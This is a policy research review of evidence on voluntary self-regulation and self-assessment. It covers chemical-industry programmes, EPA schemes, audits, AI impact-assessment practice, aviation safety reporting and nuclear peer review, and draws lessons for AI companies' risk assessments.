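King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type. Firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be large and well known, and were dirtier than others in the same line of business. From 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small but statistically significant, at about 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8.

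The programme's apparent harm was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own past. That test is weak here because it can estimate the effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and membership grew from just 130 firms to 160. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did no good.

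They also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. The gap remained significant when they compared firms with their own past. They suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that hadn't joined, or that members may have reported their emissions more fully in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were. The period before the programme is also short, because the government only began collecting the data in 1987.

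In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised King and Lenox's data on plant size. For most years, King and Lenox had estimated size from the ratio each factory reported between its output that year and the year before. A factory whose output fell by 20% should report 0.8, but might report 8 or 80.

To deal with selection bias, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the fact that a company joins Responsible Care as a whole. If local political pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly clean up the Louisiana plant, so any change there should be the effect of membership. This reasoning fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and installs it in Louisiana.

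Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper found that membership didn't reduce pollution relative to output, and that it raised toxic air pollution by 7–9% in several versions of the analysis. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), used a larger sample and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. The estimate changed so much between the two papers that its size shouldn't be taken too literally, but neither paper found any benefit, and neither did King and Lenox.

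One possible reason membership made plants dirtier is that members had less to fear from outsiders. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members received fewer planned safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower. Environmental inspectors may not have behaved the same way, but if they did, a company could have gained from joining without doing anything else.

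### The same programme and accidents

Responsible Care looks much better in the accident figures. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. They again used an instrument, regulators' pressure on a firm over pollution, which could push it to join but shouldn't affect accidents directly. That assumption is debatable, because a plant that overhauls its equipment to satisfy pollution inspectors may also become safer. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

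Even the smaller figure represents a benefit of about $180 million a year by their calculation. The cost-benefit model would predict the contrast with pollution, because an explosion hurts the company, while legal emissions mostly affect the neighbours. Even if the programme couldn't enforce its standards on either subject, it could still have helped managers who already wanted fewer explosions by telling them how other companies prevent them.

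This is the best statistical evidence for self-regulation without sanctions, and a reason not to conclude from the pollution studies that the codes were just for show.

### Adding independent certification

The chemical association later made the programme stricter by requiring outside certification. It announced the requirement in 2002, launched it in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and plants to confirm that it has a working management system, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly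 helped improve the programme.

The change is a good test because the association required certification of all its members instead of letting the keenest volunteer. Researchers can compare the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change in non-members' emissions over the same years, which removes any trend that affected the whole industry. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either.

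| Study | Sample | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Membership and pollution | No benefit; members possibly slower to improve |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership and pollution | 15.9% more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership and accidents | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year |
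| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification and pollution | No discernible effect |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification and accidents | No significant effect |

These results count against the idea that outside audits are enough to fix a weak voluntary programme. The audits may have had an effect too small to detect, but probably not a large one.

The most likely reason is that auditors certified companies for having procedures to set and review goals, whatever their emissions were. The programme may also have had little left to add. According to Vidovic and colleagues, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original codes by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do most of them anyway.

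### Did 33/50 reduce toxic emissions?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its first voluntary programme, 33/50, in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 highly toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring the request or for joining and then missing the targets.

Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* reports that only a small percentage of the firms in any industry took part in the voluntary programme, but that these firms produced a large share of the toxic emissions. A programme with low uptake can therefore still cover much of the problem. The same could be true of AI, where a few companies train the most capable models.

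Emissions of the 17 chemicals fell a lot, but economists have argued about whether the programme was responsible. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon studied chemical companies and concluded in 1999 that it had reduced emissions. In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (2007), Vidovic and Neha Khanna studied firms that the EPA had invited to join in 1991, across 19 industry groups, and found that the decline up to 1995 was part of a trend unrelated to the programme.

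An existing trend in emissions could cause this disagreement. A firm whose emissions were already falling by 10% a year would cut them by 34% in four years without doing anything extra for the EPA's programme. If it joined, it could report the 34% accurately but wrongly credit the programme. To find the programme's effect, a researcher has to estimate what emissions would have been without it, and reasonable people can disagree about that estimate.

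Both sides agree that the firms that joined were not typical. According to Innes and Sam (2008), earlier studies found that firms joined partly for green marketing and partly because they worried about liability. Vidovic and Khanna thought the programme may have attracted some of the worst polluters.

Studies disagree about whether voluntary programmes work. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues listed five that found the programmes effective, including Khanna and Damon's and Innes and Sam's, and about as many that found them useless or worse. Resources (2007), the magazine of the institute Resources for the Future, reviewed several programmes and found no convincing evidence of dramatic improvement. It concluded that voluntary programmes are hard to argue for where the aim is a major change in behaviour. That seems about right for 33/50. If the programme had transformed its members,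 economists would probably not still have been arguing 15 years later about whether its effect was good or bad.

Unlike a risk self-assessment, the 33/50 programme also had a numerical target, and the government published the data, so anybody could see whether a company's emissions had halved. Critics can check much less about a promise to "assess risks thoroughly", so such a promise would probably produce worse results than 33/50 did.

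### ISO 14001 and Sustainable Slopes

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how companies manage their environmental impact. Like Responsible Care, it prescribes procedures rather than pollution limits, but it has always required outside audits.

Some early studies found that certified firms did much better, but the studies' methods were poor. Vidovic and colleagues point out that one had no data on uncertified firms. In two others, the managers who rated the standard's effects were probably the ones who had decided to adopt it.

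Two later studies, by Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Michael Toffel (2006), used different methods to compare certified and uncertified plants over time. Both found that certified plants reduced their emissions more. Potoski and Prakash attributed this to outside audits, which they argued can make firms follow a programme's rules even if nobody publishes the audit reports. But King and others (2005) found that certification wasn't associated with falling emissions and was mainly a sign to outsiders that a company was working on its management system.

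The ski industry's Sustainable Slopes programme relied on ski areas to assess themselves, with no outside audit. Rivera, de Leon and Koerber found in 2006 that its participants did not perform better environmentally than other ski areas.

Of the programmes in the two most systematic studies, the audited one worked and the unaudited one didn't. The theory of voluntary clubs predicts this, so people often cite the two programmes together. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because factories and ski resorts differ in many other ways. The Responsible Care results, which show no effect, are a better test because they cover the same programme before and after it introduced audits, and its certification was modelled on ISO 14001.

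These findings may differ because companies choose to seek ISO 14001 certification, while the chemical association imposed certification on its members. The researchers tried to correct for this, but some of the apparent benefit of ISO 14001 may still be due to the kind of company that seeks it. Or perhaps audits help companies that want to improve and do little for the rest.

Customers may matter as well. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how far to comply depending on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, and what sanctions they expected from customers. All of these firms had passed an audit, so a certificate evidently leaves a lot of room for compliance that exists only on paper.

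A meta-analysis by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes from 1999 to 2007 and also had disappointing results, according to EPOnline's *Study* (2008). Darnall blamed weak goals and said companies outside a programme may set themselves tougher ones. Pooling studies makes the average more precise, but it can't remove a selection bias that the original studies share.

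### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

The studies above compare members with non-members. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel asked which of the firms that had promised to police themselves did so, a question closer to the one about AI companies.

Under its Audit Policy, the EPA reduces fines for companies that find, promptly report and fix their own violations. Some of these companies also commit to keep policing themselves. This commitment is voluntary, but the EPA enforces the pollution laws behind it. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) followed industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see whether those that made the commitment later complied better.

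They found that three things affected whether plants followed through:

- Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely.
- They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions.
- Plants with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep it.

The first two findings can both be true because surveillance and threats, though both forms of pressure, act at different times. Surveillance continues after a firm makes a promise and makes the promise riskier to break. A threat made beforehand gives the firm a reason to promise something, but the threat may go away once the firm has promised.

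Short and Toffel think that a firm which volunteers because it believes self-policing is right will keep doing it, and that an explicit threat undermines this motive. A more mundane explanation is that threats bring in firms that never wanted to take part. Regulators should avoid threats if they damage good motives. But if threats merely attract less willing firms, they may still do some good, because a few of those firms will keep a promise that none of them would otherwise have made.

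Either way, the finding complicates the prediction that voluntary effort increases when a law looks close. A credible threat may produce more promises while making the average promise worth less. Judging the threat by the number of companies that signed up would overestimate its effect.

The main weakness is that regulators didn't assign inspections or threats at random. They chose which plants to watch, and those plants may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. A heavily watched plant also has good reasons to comply apart from its promise, though Short and Toffel compared the effect of the promise under different amounts of surveillance.

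*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), a companion study, found that firms which disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved their compliance and environmental performance. An earlier version found strong evidence of this only among plants with clean records, which supports the finding about past records. Self-policing therefore seems to work best for the companies that regulators have least reason to worry about.

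Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of the plants that had committed to police themselves. This fairly rewarded the plants that were improving and saved inspectors' time. But it weakened the surveillance that, according to Short and Toffel's evidence, made firms likely to keep their commitment.

Voluntary programmes are also limited by what firms choose to disclose. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations under the Audit Policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught. Large companies were more likely to use the policy, and they tended to disclose reporting failures, such as late or missing paperwork, more than illegal emissions. The study also found no evidence that inspections encouraged firms to disclose. This is compatible with Short and Toffel's result, because inspections could affect what firms do after disclosing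 without affecting whether they disclose.

### Changing who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to have outside auditors measure their pollution, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements as a check. The remaining plants kept the old system.

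Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were usually higher. The new arrangement made auditors more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants they falsely reported as compliant. The plants with the new auditors then cut their pollution.

Selection bias can't explain the difference, because the researchers assigned plants at random. But they changed the choice of auditor, the source of the money and the checks all at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. The plants also faced legal limits and a regulator who could punish them. A more truthful report might have much less effect if it went to someone with no power to act on it.

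The experiment tested outside audits rather than self-assessment, but it is relevant because an auditor whom the company picks and pays can behave much like the company's own staff. If Responsible Care's members hired their own certifiers, as companies usually do, that may partly explain why certification had no visible effect. An AI developer that chooses and pays the outsiders who test its models creates the same conflict of interest.

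### Self-reports and inspections in Norway

The Norwegian experiment tested self-assessment more directly. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, randomly assigned some firms to audit themselves and report any environmental violations, and others to be visited by inspectors. The inspectors found more violations than the self-auditing firms reported. Because assignment was random, the inspected firms shouldn't have had more violations to begin with.

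Telle interprets the gap as evasion. Some of it could also be ignorance, because a manager filling in the form for the first time may not know what to look for, while an inspector who visits many plants does. The result is the same for anyone relying on the form, but training would help only with ignorance.

This finding also casts some doubt on the American pollution studies, which use emissions figures that the factories report themselves. The studies would make Responsible Care look worse than it was if its members reported more honestly than other companies, and better if they reported less honestly.

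Telle also found that telling firms audits would become more frequent had no detectable effect on their compliance, whereas firms complied substantially better after an audit. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect from the announcement. Still, the result is weak evidence against the idea that Canadian departments began screening their proposals because they had seen auditors criticise other departments and expected to be next.

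Both experiments apply only partly to risk assessments. Inspectors in Norway and Gujarat could check a report against a legal requirement or a measurement from a chimney. An inspector has no similar way to check a company's claim that a severe accident is unlikely, so a misleading assessment would be harder to catch and probably more tempting to write.

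## Interviews and surveys on why staff skip or finish an assessment

Employees at a large audio-streaming company filled in 107 algorithmic impact assessments, but their teams often lacked the time or engineers to run the tests the company's guidance called for. Researchers who rely on emissions data can't see a problem like this because they treat each firm as a single decision-maker. Interviews can reveal it, but the people who agree to talk may not be typical, and most studies include only a few dozen.

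### 107 assessments at a streaming company

In 2021 the company wrote central requirements for teams that build algorithmic systems, partly to prepare for future laws. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) analysed the resulting assessments of the company's personalisation, recommendation and subscription systems. They also interviewed eight employees: engineers, product leaders and the liaisons who helped teams through the process. The assessment was an internal rule, and the researchers mention no penalty for teams that ignored it.

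The form had more than two dozen questions, and staff gave fairly specific answers. For example, they noted that a model for compiling an artist's songs left out artists with too few tracks. They also warned that recommendations could favour musicians who were already popular, that search might work worse for niche genres, and that errors could cut off genuine subscribers. The assessments were substantive, and the process led to improvements in recommendations and search.

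Much of the trouble came after teams had identified a possible harm. They often had no agreed way to measure it and no threshold at which to act. Some had inherited old systems in a reorganisation and didn't fully understand them. Others relied on another team's system and struggled to get that team to treat their problem as urgent. Even teams that wanted to investigate further struggled to put this ahead of other product work until the company made it an official priority.

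Telling employees that assessments were "the right thing to do" didn't always motivate them. Ashar and colleagues recommend including assessment work in performance reviews, which would give the employees who do it some of the benefit.

The study covers only finished assessments, so it can't show much about why teams skip them. The 107 assessments covered "a significant portion" of the systems that product teams considered high priority, but that phrase is too vague to give a completion rate.

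### Students try three forms

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested impact assessment forms with 38 university students in an 80-minute class. The students worked in small teams, playing machine learning scientists, product managers and representatives of users. Each team filled in a form from the Canadian government, a US government council or Microsoft. Half the teams assessed an imaginary general-purpose video chatbot, and the other half assessed one that interviewed job applicants.

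The forms seem to have influenced what the students worried about. Half of them changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. Five students newly listed stereotyping as a top concern, and all five had used Microsoft's form. The class's average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5. But no comparison group discussed the product without a form, so the discussion may have caused some of the change.

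The students complained about vague wording, unfamiliar legal terms and yes-or-no questions that hid important differences. One pointed out that the Canadian form often asked only whether a procedure existed, so an organisation could write whatever in-house procedure it liked. Another wanted to see which answers would lower the risk score, perhaps only to understand the scoring, but a department could use such a feature to choose convenient answers.

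All three forms worked less well for the general-purpose chatbot, because parts of them were written for systems with a particular use. Frontier developers would have the same difficulty if they borrowed a form designed for a benefits system.

Students can help find confusing questions, because a term that people with intermediate knowledge of machine learning can't understand will also confuse some professionals. But students can't show whether a professional would fill in the form at work, because the students' instructor assigned it and set aside time for it, and they had no product to launch.

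### Ethics staff who couldn't delay a launch

Researchers studied what hindered responsible AI work before the recent boom in generative AI. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed staff at major companies about the organisational structures that helped or hindered it. Madaio and others (2020) studied checklists for finding unfair treatment in AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff rarely made such checklists part of their daily work at the time.

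*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The ethics workers' colleagues were mostly friendly and often said they wanted to help. But product managers controlled the schedule and resisted recommendations that would delay a launch. One former employee described the typical response as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

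The ethics workers generally had no authority to require changes before a launch, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Teams often consulted them only after training the model, when changes were expensive. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

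Companies judged staff by figures such as revenue and user numbers, so an employee who delayed a product to examine a risk could damage their own career. One man left his job partly because he expected to have to blow the whistle without any protection if something went wrong.

Most of these interviewees had jobs promoting ethics, so they may have underestimated their colleagues' reasons for saying no. The researchers also interviewed a director outside ethics at a large technology company. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, but he said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues rarely came up.

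### The same obstacles in 2025 and 2026

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. They found that staff are more aware of the risks, more companies have specialists, and some employees' performance targets now include documentation. In one of the studies, a researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

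More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies gave this work too little support compared with building and releasing AI. Recent studies still describe short deadlines, unclear responsibility for documentation, and managers who object when the work costs money or delays a launch. These problems are worse at start-ups than at large companies. GAO found a similar lack of authority in the privacy offices of American agencies, so the problem isn't limited to technology firms.

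The count of 120 papers doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies have this problem, because most of the studies relied on interviews, and researchers who ask about obstacles will hear about them. Most of the studies also examined older kinds of AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pressures may differ.

Lack of time can also lead staff to waste effort. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports interviews with people who measure whether language models demean or stereotype groups. Some built new measurement tools because they didn't have time to look for existing ones. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a research review, similarly reports that staff who don't record information while building a system often forget it, and that reconstructing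 it later takes longer and produces more errors.

The evidence is weakest on whether staff avoid writing down risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies tend to suppress written evidence of danger unless a rule requires that evidence, and cites legal advice that warns businesses about incriminating emails. This claim does not come from interviews, which may be a poor way to test it, since an employee who left a danger out of a document is unlikely to tell a researcher. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached refused to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

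The streaming company's staff wrote down many risks, which is evidence against a general reluctance to do so. But a recommendation that disadvantages a little-known musician is less likely to end up in court than a danger to someone's life.

### Endorsing the principle and doing the work

In a 2024 survey of Australian businesses, 78% agreed with a set of statements about responsible AI, but only 29% had put the practices in place, according to Western Independent's *AI accountability in business* (2024). The market research firm Fifth Quadrant ran the survey, with sponsorship from the Australian government's National AI Centre. Organisations had adopted an average of 12 of 38 practices, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024).

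The gap was still there a year later. Only 23% of organisations had fully implemented human oversight, and many overestimated their capabilities, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025). The firm had also put its questionnaire online so that any organisation could assess itself and receive a tailored report. Nearly 250 did so, which Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* describes as "a strong signal" of how seriously businesses take responsible AI. That number is weak evidence without a count of the organisations that could have used the tool.

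According to Thomson Reuters, a study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO used public information on nearly 3,000 companies and found that 72% conducted no impact assessments for AI. That figure may include companies that assess their systems privately, so the true share could be much lower.

A survey of executives by the consultancy EY found evidence to the contrary. The executives reported that only slightly fewer companies had reached each stage of responsible AI than the stage before it, and that almost all of the rest planned to act. But EY sells advice on responsible AI, and executives may know more about their company's policies than about what its engineers do, so they could truthfully report having a policy, a committee and a form that most teams ignore.

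How a survey is scored also matters. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, surveyed senior executives at 1,000 large organisations for Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture. They gave credit for a safeguard only if it was fully in operation, which is stricter than asking about plans. But they asked only about safeguards against risks the executive had already identified as relevant, so an organisation that overlooked a risk lost no points for not addressing it.

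### What a better form can fix

The table separates the obstacles that a better form could remove from those that need someone with authority, or a change in incentives.

| Obstacle | Evidence | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or unfamiliar wording | Johnson and Heidari; Ashar and colleagues | Design: plain terms and worked examples |
| Questions that don't fit the system | Johnson and Heidari; Deng and colleagues | Design: versions for different kinds of AI |
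| No threshold for action | Ashar and colleagues; Ali and colleagues | Both: a good measure, and someone who can set the limit |
| No time allotted | Ashar and colleagues; Deng and colleagues | Authority: a manager puts the work in the schedule |
| Nobody clearly responsible | Ashar and colleagues; Deng and colleagues | Authority: a named owner |
| No power to delay a launch | Ali and colleagues | Authority: a gatekeeper |
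| Careers depend on other work | Ali and colleagues; *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* | Incentives: credit in reviews and promotions |
| Fear of a damaging written record | Mostly argument | Incentives: a duty to document, or legal protection |

Design and authority overlap somewhat. A shorter form takes less time to complete, and a form that names the person responsible can settle an argument about ownership. But rewording a form can't give a junior employee the power to stop a product.

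### Do people ignore forms because they are badly designed?

Plenty of evidence points to bad design. More than 100 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed reported that tools and guidelines were too abstract to apply to real projects. At the streaming company, academic terms often seemed too vague to prompt any action, even after training. *Putting AI ethics to work* compares AI ethics tools with established kinds of assessment and audit, and also finds gaps in the tools.

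Designers can make better forms when they consult the people who will use them. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, developed a template with 14 people who work on AI and 6 compliance experts at a large technology company. Another 13 people judged a completed example to be more thorough than a report based on the usual structure. Because they rated a finished report, the test doesn't show whether a busy team would fill in the template. Teams also have many other forms to choose from, as Bogucka and colleagues cite a count of 38 methods of AI impact assessment by 2021.

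The best evidence that poor design isn't the main reason staff skip assessments comes from a technology organisation that did most of what designers recommend. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed about 22 hours of its meetings and working sessions and interviewed two members of its AI governance team and three data scientists. The organisation supplied templates, step-by-step instructions, training and personal coaching. The researchers had come to help improve these tools, but concluded that the bigger problem was that data scientists didn't want to use them.

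Staff largely ignored the assessment templates. One developer said she would use them only if she had to. Another team filled them in afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns with a project, one data scientist immediately said there were none.

This was a single organisation, and its templates may still not have been good enough. The unused Canadian scan is stronger evidence against blaming the design, because departments used the same short form far more often for proposals to Cabinet than for proposals to their own minister, and bad design can't explain that difference.

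In the cost-benefit model, which uses invented figures, an organisation that nobody checked would do slightly better by skipping the assessment even if the form took no staff time, because the drawbacks of having a written record would outweigh the value of what it learned. Making the assessment easier may therefore not be enough. Design would also have to make it more valuable to the people doing it.

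Nahar and colleagues used a language model to write short stories about surprising harms that a participant's own system might cause. In one example, software for scheduling repairs neglects a lift because only one employee, who is disabled, uses it. The researchers tested the stories on 29 people who work on AI, most of whom had no particular interest in its ethics. Those who saw the surprising stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw ordinary ones, and came up with five times as many new categories of harm.

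This large effect shows that presentation can matter a lot even to people who start out indifferent. But the participants were taking part in a study, and the researchers didn't test whether the effect lasted. The stories also worked by getting people to spend more time on the assessment, and time is what staff in the other studies most often said they didn't have.

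## Case histories of industries that do assess themselves

Busy employees sometimes complete paperwork about risk voluntarily. In June 2026, American pilots, flight attendants, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others sent 11,992 reports of mistakes and hazards to a voluntary, confidential system, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). American nuclear operators have let staff from other companies inspect their plants since the 1980s. The German government hoped the threat of a law would get the country's large companies to examine themselves for human rights abuses, but fewer than one in five did what it asked.

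### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, pilots from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

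The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, decided to collect reports of such near misses. But the FAA also punishes people who break its rules, and it recognised that this would discourage them from trusting the system, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts. It therefore asked NASA, the space agency, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how a report moves through it:

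1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper. A strip at the top holds their name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to whoever is able to fix the problem.
3. Analysts choose some reports for closer study. They combine reports of the same event and may phone the reporter with questions.
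4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter, stamped with the date, and removes all other identifying details.
5. The anonymous version of a fully analysed report goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. NASA keeps reports confidential, except those about accidents and crimes, which it passes to the authorities with the names attached.

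The reporter also gets some protection from penalties. Apart from those accidents and crimes, the FAA can't use a report as evidence against anyone, but it may learn about the same incident in another way, for example from a controller. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what happens then. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

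- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person reported the incident to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot reported in time. The regulator has to accept this proof but can't read the report itself, so the strip is worth having, unlike a risk assessment that may end up in court.

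### What 12,000 reports a month can't show

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million. People use the system heavily, but we can't calculate a completion rate because nobody knows how many incidents they could have reported.

The FAA warns against using the reports to measure trends. For example, reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, but that doesn't mean pilots had become more careful or less honest. Reports to a separate programme for business aviation fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists safer flying and less reporting as possible contributors.

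Comparisons between professions have the same problem. Mechanics filed 289 of the June 2026 reports, while flight attendants filed 2,022. There may be fewer mechanics, or they may make fewer mistakes or be less inclined to report them. Airlines can also send NASA copies of reports from their own internal systems, so some of the growth may reflect better data links rather than a greater willingness to report mistakes.

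NASA doesn't investigate most reports, so it can't vouch for their accuracy. Even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, according to the FAA. InvestigateWest reported that staff fully processed only 20% of reports, at a time when the system's budget had been flat since 1997.

Some reports lead to changes. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather, and the FAA said it would correct a chart that showed the wrong direction for a holding pattern. But NASA can't order anyone to fix anything, and it issued only 35 alerts in June 2026.

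The system's success supports the idea that people disclose more when disclosure is safe, but it can't show which part matters most, because the system combined an independent operator, anonymity and a waiver of penalties. A pilot's report is also somewhat easier to make than an honest risk assessment, which may delay a whole project. The pilot describes something that has already happened, and the report doesn't delay the next flight.

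### Nuclear plants and their peers

The American nuclear industry asks whole organisations to undergo assessment. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the classic account of how the US nuclear industry regulated itself after the Three Mile Island accident, and considers it a surprising success. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling drew on this account when it studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. Each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island, but afterwards the utilities came to see the unsafe ones among them as a threat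 to everyone.

Membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is legally voluntary, but every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always belonged. INPO now has 22 members, according to its own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Its teams visit each plant about every two years. Unlike in the aviation system, the number of eligible participants is known, so uptake and completion can be calculated, and both are close to 100%.

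The oil spill commission reported that in 2011 an inspection team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were peers from other companies who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two on the report. They also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes.

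Each plant got a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of plants got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

Executives face pressure from the industry's mutual insurer as well as embarrassment. The insurer charges plants with good grades less. It also requires plants to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, and no plant has ever tried the second option. In 2011 the insurer could look at the grades but not take copies. Members have since authorised INPO to give it copies of the full evaluation reports.

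Nuclear operators also have a legal stake in each other's safety, because each must contribute to the damages if another's reactor has a serious enough accident. Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the regulator, argues that this "suicide pact" is what led to INPO. It probably helped, but the law predates Three Mile Island, and the industry founded INPO only after that accident had made the danger obvious.

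### The regulator behind INPO

INPO can press a failing member company's chief executive, then go to its board, and finally suspend the company's membership. Unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, INPO has no legal power to close a plant.

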